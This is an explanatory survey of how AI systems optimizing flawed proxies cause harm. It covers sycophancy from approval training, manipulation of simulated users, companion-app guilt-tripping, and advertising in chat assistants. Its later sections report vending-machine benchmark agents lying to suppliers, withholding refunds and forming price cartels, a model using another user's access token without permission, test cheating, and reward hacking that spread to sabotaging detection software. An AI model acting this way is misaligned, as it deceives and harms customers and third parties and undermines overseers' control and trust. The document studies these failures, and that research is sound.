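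Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's values a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / a.

Here a is a capable system's highest chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the worlds it might face. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the system would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. If performance must average 0.5, and the system would achieve 0.01 by pursuing an unrelated goal, after an allowance for variation, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective must then contain at least 2.3 million bits.

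That is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are much rarer or individual outcomes are much harder to reach. Marklund and colleagues think both are likely. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether the next one is. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value but still treats the groups as unrelated. People and trained models can generalize across groups, which should reduce the information required, although nobody has worked out by how much.

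The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the system must balance the proxy against staying close to its starting behaviour, with λ setting how strongly the proxy counts. Even if the designer can supply very little information, some proxy with some λ above zero will do better than the starting behaviour. The theorem requires only that some policies that looked equally good at the start are really better than others.

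In the shop, this balance makes each offer's new share proportional to its old share × e^(λ × revenue). Suppose the starting behaviour gives the warranty to 1% of customers and divides the rest equally among the original offers. The last column leaves out the warranty.

| Strength of the proxy, λ | Share offered the warranty | Average revenue | Average benefit | Average benefit without the warranty |
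|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.03 | 2.62 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.43 | 2.93 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 13% | 2.89 | 2.77 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 59% | 4.12 | 0.40 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 92% | 4.84 | −1.53 | 3.95 |

Without the warranty, more optimization keeps helping customers, but with it available, a little helps them and a lot hurts them. A setting of λ = 3 that had served customers well for years would therefore become harmful on the day the shop became able to offer the warranty. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good setting exists, but not that anyone can find it. Revenue doesn't help locate it, because revenue rises all the way down the table.

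### How often real proxies fail

The usual objection to theorems like these is that proving a proxy can fail gives little evidence of how often real proxies do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to their own results in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine designers who test a system's values before letting it act, and ask whether a disastrous proxy could pass the test.

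In one example, a system controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. A proxy can rate three settings exactly as people do and still give its highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. Cross and colleagues prove that with a continuous range of states, however small a share of states a test allows a proxy to get wrong, some disastrous proxy will pass, because a narrow spike in its score at the worst state is enough to make it disastrous.

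Listing everything people care about may not be enough either. A restaurant's system might count both meals served and customer satisfaction, but weigh them so badly that it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues admit that the spiked proxy is unnatural and that ordinary training might almost never produce one. Their model doesn't include how likely training is to produce each possible proxy, which they would need to know to estimate the risk. The simulations can't be used to estimate these likelihoods either. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell for five of nine proxies, but they had deliberately built all nine to be flawed.

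This is a good objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. It is less reassuring about a system that has just gained an action, because an optimizer searches for high-scoring actions rather than sampling them at random. An error that rarely matters in ordinary use can then matter a great deal. In the last table, the warranty rose from 1 offer in 100 to 92 because the proxy overrated it.

If a proxy is within e of the true objective for every available option, measured on the same scale, the option that maximizes the proxy is at most 2e worse than the best option by the true objective. At worst, the proxy overrates the chosen option by e and underrates the best one by e. The guarantee still holds after adding an action if the proxy is just as accurate for that action, but someone has to try the action or predict its effects to find out.

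## Chat assistants trained on approval and use, 2022 to 2026

Every reply from a chat assistant is an action, and an assistant has far more actions to choose from than a feed or a shop. A recommender that picks three videos from 20 has 1,140 possible sets, while an assistant that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible replies. Nearly all of these replies are nonsense. The rest include good advice, flattery, sales talk and lies, and a company can test only a tiny share of them before release.

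### Learning from ratings

Companies usually build an assistant in three stages. They train a language model to continue text, then to imitate good replies, and finally use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. To get the ratings, they typically pay people to compare two replies to the same question. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score r so that

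chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. The assistant then trains on these scores.

The score is a proxy for how much a reply helps. People rate a reply after reading it, as GroupLens readers did with articles, so an empty answer with a good first line should do badly. But they rate it before acting on it, and often can't check whether medical or legal advice is right. Companies therefore add other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for correctness, safety and agreement with the company's written principles, as well as for replies that users like.

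### How far assistants resemble recommenders

Like feeds, assistants learn from people's immediate reactions, and companies test new versions on a small share of users. But assistants also follow instructions, so someone who wants blunt criticism can ask for it, while very few people adjust a feed's controls. A feed also revises its profile of each user after every click, whereas the model behind an assistant usually stays the same for everyone until the next update.

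Paid raters provide some protection too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Ratings from users remove this protection, because a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user. Memory of earlier chats reveals more, and lets an assistant tailor its replies to one person without retraining.

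Some companies have trained chatbots to increase how much people use them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes a reward model that the companion app Chai trained on signs that users would keep talking. The chatbot drafted several replies, and Chai used the reward model to reject those with low scores. In tests on new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Chai's system resembled a feed that maximizes session length, but it wrote the content as well as selecting it.

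### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

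In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it said that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new reward contributed.

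| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just begun to reward directly, as well as preferences between replies and patterns of use. Only the expert testers noticed something wrong, and OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial had responded well.

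Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but some people may be happy for years with an assistant that always agrees with them.

GPT-4o could already flatter people before the update, so the main cause was a change in the reward. Memory may have played a smaller part. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

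### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had tested a reward of this kind the year before. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users.

The trained model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed in a way they could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model could discover them only through random variation in its replies.

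Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from how they described themselves, and behaved properly with everyone else.

Some invented approval rates show why targeting pays:

| Policy | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
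|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

If the system had to treat everyone alike, it would give sound advice. Once it can tell users apart, the third policy becomes possible and scores highest. The system's developers would see average approval rise by 1.2 points and might take this as a small improvement.

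Standard tests could miss the harm as well. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A developer would find this harder to detect than a false confirmation.

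The study used no real users, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, so its results can't show how often a commercial assistant would learn such behavior. But a small susceptible group is enough for a model to learn it, at least with this kind of training. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, also became more harmful. Rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps did not make it significantly worse, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

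### Competing for an audience

Companies also use language models to write for an audience, and reward them for winning its approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to appeal more to simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Setting | Gain for the model's side | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
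| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful. Disinformation rose by 188.6%, to nearly three times its previous level, which could still be a small amount if there was little to begin with. The audiences were simulated, and real customers may be better or worse at spotting a false claim. They can also return a product and leave a bad review, which would make some lies less profitable.

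The models could already write lies before this training, so El and Zou's experiment tests stronger optimization of a flawed measure rather than a wider action space. The action space still mattered, because the models wrote the sales pitches themselves, and a system that only ranked honest pitches could not have made them deceptive.

### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot can use its reply to try to keep them there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The researchers had a language model play the user, chat for a while and then say it was leaving. They then checked the app's reply for manipulation.

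A study of six companion apps found manipulation in roughly four in ten replies to users' goodbyes. Some chatbots implied that leaving would hurt them, while others pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. The wellness app Flourish did none of this, so companion apps can evidently work without manipulation.

In experiments with American adults, manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement afterward by up to 14 times. The increase is probably so large because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. People also felt manipulated and became more inclined to quit the app. These replies would still count as a success if session length were the only measure.

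The audit can't show why the chatbots reply this way. Developers may have instructed them to or rewarded longer chats, or the models may have imitated clingy characters in fiction.

Outsiders face a similar difficulty with ordinary assistants, which often end a reply with a question. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, found that ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of its replies that recommended products, and Google's Gemini in 94%. Such a question can improve the advice and prolong the chat, and outsiders can't separate the two effects by counting messages.

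### Sycophancy and dependence in real users

Experiments with people support part of the simulation results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

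This study is the best evidence here that approval can rise while an assistant serves people worse, because the users were real and the researchers assigned the assistants at random. It does not fully measure welfare, since some participants may have been right about their conflict and the researchers measured participants' intentions rather than what happened to the relationship.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the study randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A stronger test would be to pay a random group to use the assistant less, as Allcott and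 colleagues did with social media.

### Political persuasion

Unlike a list of links, an assistant can also answer objections and adapt its argument to the person. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

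Researchers had instructed the chatbots in these studies to persuade people, but training an assistant on approval favors agreeing with people over changing their minds. In Williams and colleagues' political setting, the model learned to endorse whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

### Advertising in assistants

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 31 August they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published that October, reports totals of 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers.

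Google and Microsoft also place advertisements in their AI search products, mostly by extending existing advertising campaigns to them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

OpenAI set out its limits on advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It said that advertisements do not influence answers and that they appear labeled and separate from the answer. During the test, the company would not show them near the topics of health, mental health or politics, or to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18. It also said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Users can avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages.

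OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's advertising separate from its answers partly by technical means. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one model reads the chat and proposes advertisements, an auction sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. These steps use different models and code from those that write the answer. In effect, the advertising system has a small action space. It can choose an advertisement and place it below a reply, but it can't edit the reply.

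Outside tests support some of these limits:

| Stated limit | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Advertisements stay apart from the answer | Researchers who collected early advertisements found them clearly separated |
| Advertisers do not influence answers | In 96.37% of placements, the advertiser was not among the answer's sources |
| No advertisements near politics | Some appeared on queries in a "News & Politics" category |

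The first result comes from a study described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The second comes from *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study of 50,006 queries by the marketing software company SE Ranking. This second result is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising, because an answer can favour a company without citing its website. A better test would be to switch an advertiser's campaign on and off at random and check whether ChatGPT's recommendations change.

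The third result also comes from SE Ranking, as reported in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. It may not breach the politics rule, since all the queries were commercial and someone looking for a newspaper subscription could fall into that category. Across all categories, about one advertisement in seven was unrelated to the topic, so the matching was still unreliable.

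Checking for subtler bias will require asking the same questions many times, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT often recommended different products when they repeated a question. When recommending products, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of replies, Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. A biased answer would probably be more effective if it sounded like a friend's opinion, though these figures don't show bias towards advertisers. Such audits may soon become easier for independent researchers, who gained rights to data under the Digital Services Act when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026.

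Advertisements are also gaining abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an advertisement chat with a business-sponsored agent. These agents don't change ChatGPT's own answers, but they let advertisers try to persuade customers in conversation. In October, the company announced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards help keep advertisements out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable users.

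### When the assistant does the selling

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much that ability could matter. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some used a search page and others talked to one of five leading models.

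| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that also tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the share of books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero. A book chosen at random would be sponsored 20% of the time.

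Showing sponsored books first, which a recommender could also do, had little effect. Letting the model argue for them more than doubled the rate. Persuasion was less effective when the intent was hidden, but it still worked on many people. Labels made little difference, so the labels on ChatGPT's advertisements may offer less protection if a sponsored agent is talking to the user.

Buyers' losses in this experiment seem to have been small. Participants could swap their book for $1, and they kept it about as often in every version. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive versions and by 1 point on the search page. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others, whereas a company that pays for promotion may be selling something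 more expensive.

Assistants will also promote expensive options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the company operating the assistant gently encouraged it. Users could counter this with their own instructions, which assistants also follow. The most effective of four short requests cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. But people have to suspect a problem before they make such a request, and only 22.3% of those who talked to Salvi and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

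## Assistants that can buy, write and negotiate, 2025 to 2026

The chatbot that sold e-books could only talk, and its customers still made the choice. An assistant with tools can also pay for an order, email a supplier or change a file, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. A user can ignore a bad answer but can't unsend an email, and a seller may refuse to take back an order.

With tools, an assistant can also affect people who never agreed to deal with it. Suppose it invents a rival's quote and talks a supplier into taking $40 off a bill. The user saves $40 and gives the assistant a high rating. The supplier loses $40 but isn't asked to rate it. A customer survey would have revealed the harm from the shop's pre-ticked warranty, because it fell on the buyers, but a survey of this assistant's users would find only satisfied people. Even a perfect measure of the user's benefit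 would count the lie as a success.

### Shopping assistants that complete the purchase

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, at first only answered questions about products. In November 2025, Amazon let it place an order by itself once a product's price fell to a level the customer had chosen. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee for each completed purchase.

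Automatic buying can serve people well. Someone who wants a $100 coffee machine but would rather pay $80 can tell the assistant in advance to buy it at that price, instead of checking the price every day. A fee on completed sales is less reassuring, because the assistant's owner earns it whether or not the buyer is happy with the purchase.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But people who ask about a product may already be close to buying it. Suppose serious shoppers buy 40% of the time and casual ones 10%, and that 60% of Rufus users are serious, compared with 25% of other shoppers. Rufus users would then buy 28% of the time and other shoppers 17.5%, a 60% difference even if Rufus had no effect.

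Offering the assistant to a random half of shoppers would remove this problem, but the comparison would still measure sales rather than benefit to shoppers. Returns and repeat purchases, which the Wayfair experiment recorded, would be much better evidence of benefit.

### How buying agents choose

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. A customer's agent might search for a restaurant with certain dishes, exchange messages with several businesses and pay for the offer it accepted. The researchers had specified what each customer wanted and would pay, so they could calculate the customer's gain from every purchase.

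With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible gain. They did worse in larger and more realistic markets, and all the models tended to accept the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer, so a restaurant would gain more from speeding up its replies than from improving its food.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had agents shop on a mock page and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. The agents favoured certain positions on the page, avoided products labelled as sponsored and preferred those the site endorsed. Small changes to a product's description could considerably increase a seller's share of purchases. Sellers can therefore adapt to buying agents much as YouTube's uploaders adapted to its ranking.

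Most of these failures come from a lack of competence. Nobody rewarded the agents for taking the first offer, and a better agent might stop doing it. But when the harm comes from optimizing a flawed measure, making the agent more capable may increase it.

### A year with a vending machine

The most detailed evidence on that second kind of harm comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) simulated a vending-machine business to test whether models could stay coherent over a long task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. Agents that lose track of their orders are unlikely to exploit a measure systematically.

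Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a year to run one vending machine in San Francisco. The agent can search the internet for suppliers, email them, place orders, set prices and move stock from storage to the machine. It can also keep notes and set reminders. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so no user reads each step before the agent takes it.

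The agent is instructed to maximize profits and its bank balance, and told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. According to a news report republished by Radio Royal, the instructions for the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 were blunter and began "Do whatever it takes". Under either wording, the agent scores higher if it withholds a refund it owes or wins a discount by lying.

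### What the models did with the same tools

Andon Labs described the behavior of successive models in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances below are averages for agents working alone, while the price-fixing took place in simulations with several agents.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Price-fixing with rivals | Treatment of suppliers and customers |
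|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organized a cartel | Lied to suppliers, claimed to have paid a refund |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Some, less than before | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Proposed it repeatedly | Lied to a supplier about a rival quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds |
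| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | Never lied |

The lies were often specific and profitable. According to the fan site Claude World, Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying over 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had been buying from competitors. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda, and the supplier matched that price. It was actually paying $1.35 and had asked its current supplier for $1.00 without success. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so ordinary memory errors don't inflate these findings.

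Refunds are the simplest case, because the customer had already paid. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over six games against other agents, and that it reasoned in one of them that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game, and still won. The amount per game was roughly 1% of what the same model earned in a year on its own. Treating customers decently cost little, but Opus 5 had no reason to do it if only the bank balance mattered.

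Higher balances did not reliably come with worse conduct. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Opus 5 set a record at the time, but it beat the older Opus 4.7 by only $245. The published margins were $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, more likely because of its poor buying and stocking decisions than because of its honesty. According to Andon Labs, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high and often left the machine nearly empty. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership".

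All these agents had similar tools and the same measure of success, so differences in training probably explain most of the variation between them. The comparison is evidence of how models behave with a wide action space, but it can't isolate the effect of widening that space.

### When agents can email their rivals

Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to testing the effect of an added action. Several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is still scored separately. The price-fixing cartels in the Arena depended on having rivals and a way to contact them, which an agent working alone lacks.

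Opus 4.8 agreed with its rivals to raise prices and then charged about 34% more for its main drinks. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. A 34% increase raises the price of a $2.00 drink to $2.68. A customer willing to pay up to $2.50 no longer buys the drink and loses the 50 cents of benefit it gave them at the old price, while a customer who still buys it pays 68 cents more.

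TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Breaking a promise is bad conduct, but if these were truces in a price war, customers probably gained when they ended. Judging an agent only by whether it keeps its agreements would therefore leave out the customers those agreements were meant to exploit.

Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in its five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs found that a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

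The Arena differs from the solo version in more than email between rivals, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of email. The Arena also adds price competition, which gives agents a stronger reason to look for a way out of a price war. It lets agents report one another to a manager, who sends an automatic reply and never intervenes. The opponents also change between sets of games. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times in four games, a clear improvement on Opus 5, but neither of its opponents colluded, so it may have faced fewer tempting offers.

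A better test would keep the same rivals at the same location and turn off email between them in a random half of the games. If prices rose only when email was on, the added action would be the cause. The researchers could also record what each simulated customer would have paid, to measure the customers' losses directly.

Assistants also lied to suppliers in solo runs, where being able to email a supplier was enough for lying to occur, so no such test is needed to rule out rivals as the cause.

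### A simulation with a blunt instruction

One reason to discount these results is that no real people were cheated, as the models often recognized. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A person who bluffs at poker is not more likely to defraud a supplier, and a model that cheats in a simulation may likewise be no more likely to cheat real customers.

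However, a model that suspects it is being tested may misbehave because it thinks the victims are imaginary, or behave well because it thinks somebody is watching. The Chinese outlet 新智元 describes a third effect in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's own paper and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were tricks. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th.

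Tests in real businesses would be more convincing, but so far they have mostly shown that the agents are incompetent. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. According to the report on Radio Royal, it was prone to making things up and once told customers to expect a visit from it in a blazer and tie. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers.

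Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. One business, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503, and another, called Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Agents with so few customers have had little opportunity to mistreat them, so these results give only weak reassurance about how successful agents would behave.

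The instruction is a more serious problem, because someone who tells an agent that only the balance counts and that it should do whatever it takes may be asking for a ruthless strategy. Vending-Bench is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do for a user who simply wanted a well-run machine.

But the instruction did not require misconduct. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, and GPT-5.6 Sol won while paying refunds. The prompt never mentions collusion or deceit. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson compared the situation to tax fraud, which leaves a person with more money if it goes undetected, whether or not anyone suggested it. Ordinary firms also set crude targets. Wells Fargo told its staff how many products to sell, and some of them opened unauthorized accounts without being told to.

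The obvious experiment is to rerun the same year on Vending-Bench with one added sentence that forbids lying and price-fixing. This might help, because in a different benchmark of AI managers, described by TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. If the added sentence removed most of the misconduct, the problem would be a badly written instruction, while continued lying would point more to the models' training.

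### Acting without authorization

An agent can also go wrong by completing its task with means it wasn't given. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Anthropic. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without giving it the necessary credentials. The model found another user's access token, which works like a password, and used it without permission instead of asking for access.

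This complicates defining an action space by what engineers have connected to a system. They had connected Opus 4.6 to files and a way of running commands, and one of those files held a key to something else. A general tool can therefore widen the action space further while the agent works. This didn't require a hostile goal, since the agent was doing what the user had asked.

Cheating on tests is a related but milder problem. After improving its cheating detector, Anthropic found three more cases in which Opus 4.6 had cheated on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that it took with tools. Removing them lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%, according to the company's change log.

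In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, a month before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurred.

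### From small cheats to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether minor cheating in training stays minor, in which case a company might tolerate it. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that were open to those cheats and that Anthropic had used to train real models. One cheat was to end a program with a success signal before the tests could fail.

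When the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. In one, the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. After standard safety training on ordinary chat questions, the model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when acting as an agent.

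The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The model still cheated, but its harmful behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. Perhaps a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is a system that breaks rules, whereas one with permission learns only to cheat where it is allowed. If so, the effect of a hackable reward depends partly on how designers describe the task to the model.

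The researchers made cheating easier to discover by supplying the documents, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training has this result. It does show that harmful behavior can spread from one set of actions to another even when the second set isn't rewarded, so evaluating each new tool's own reward would miss the problem.

### Do models carry their knowledge of norms to new tools?

The shop's software chose the pre-ticked warranty because it modeled only revenue. A language model, however, has been trained on text about consent, contracts and fraud, and can recognize a dishonest act even when a tool makes it possible for the first time. If that knowledge guides its actions, designers won't need to foresee every bad action, and a wider action space should be much less dangerous than the formal models imply.

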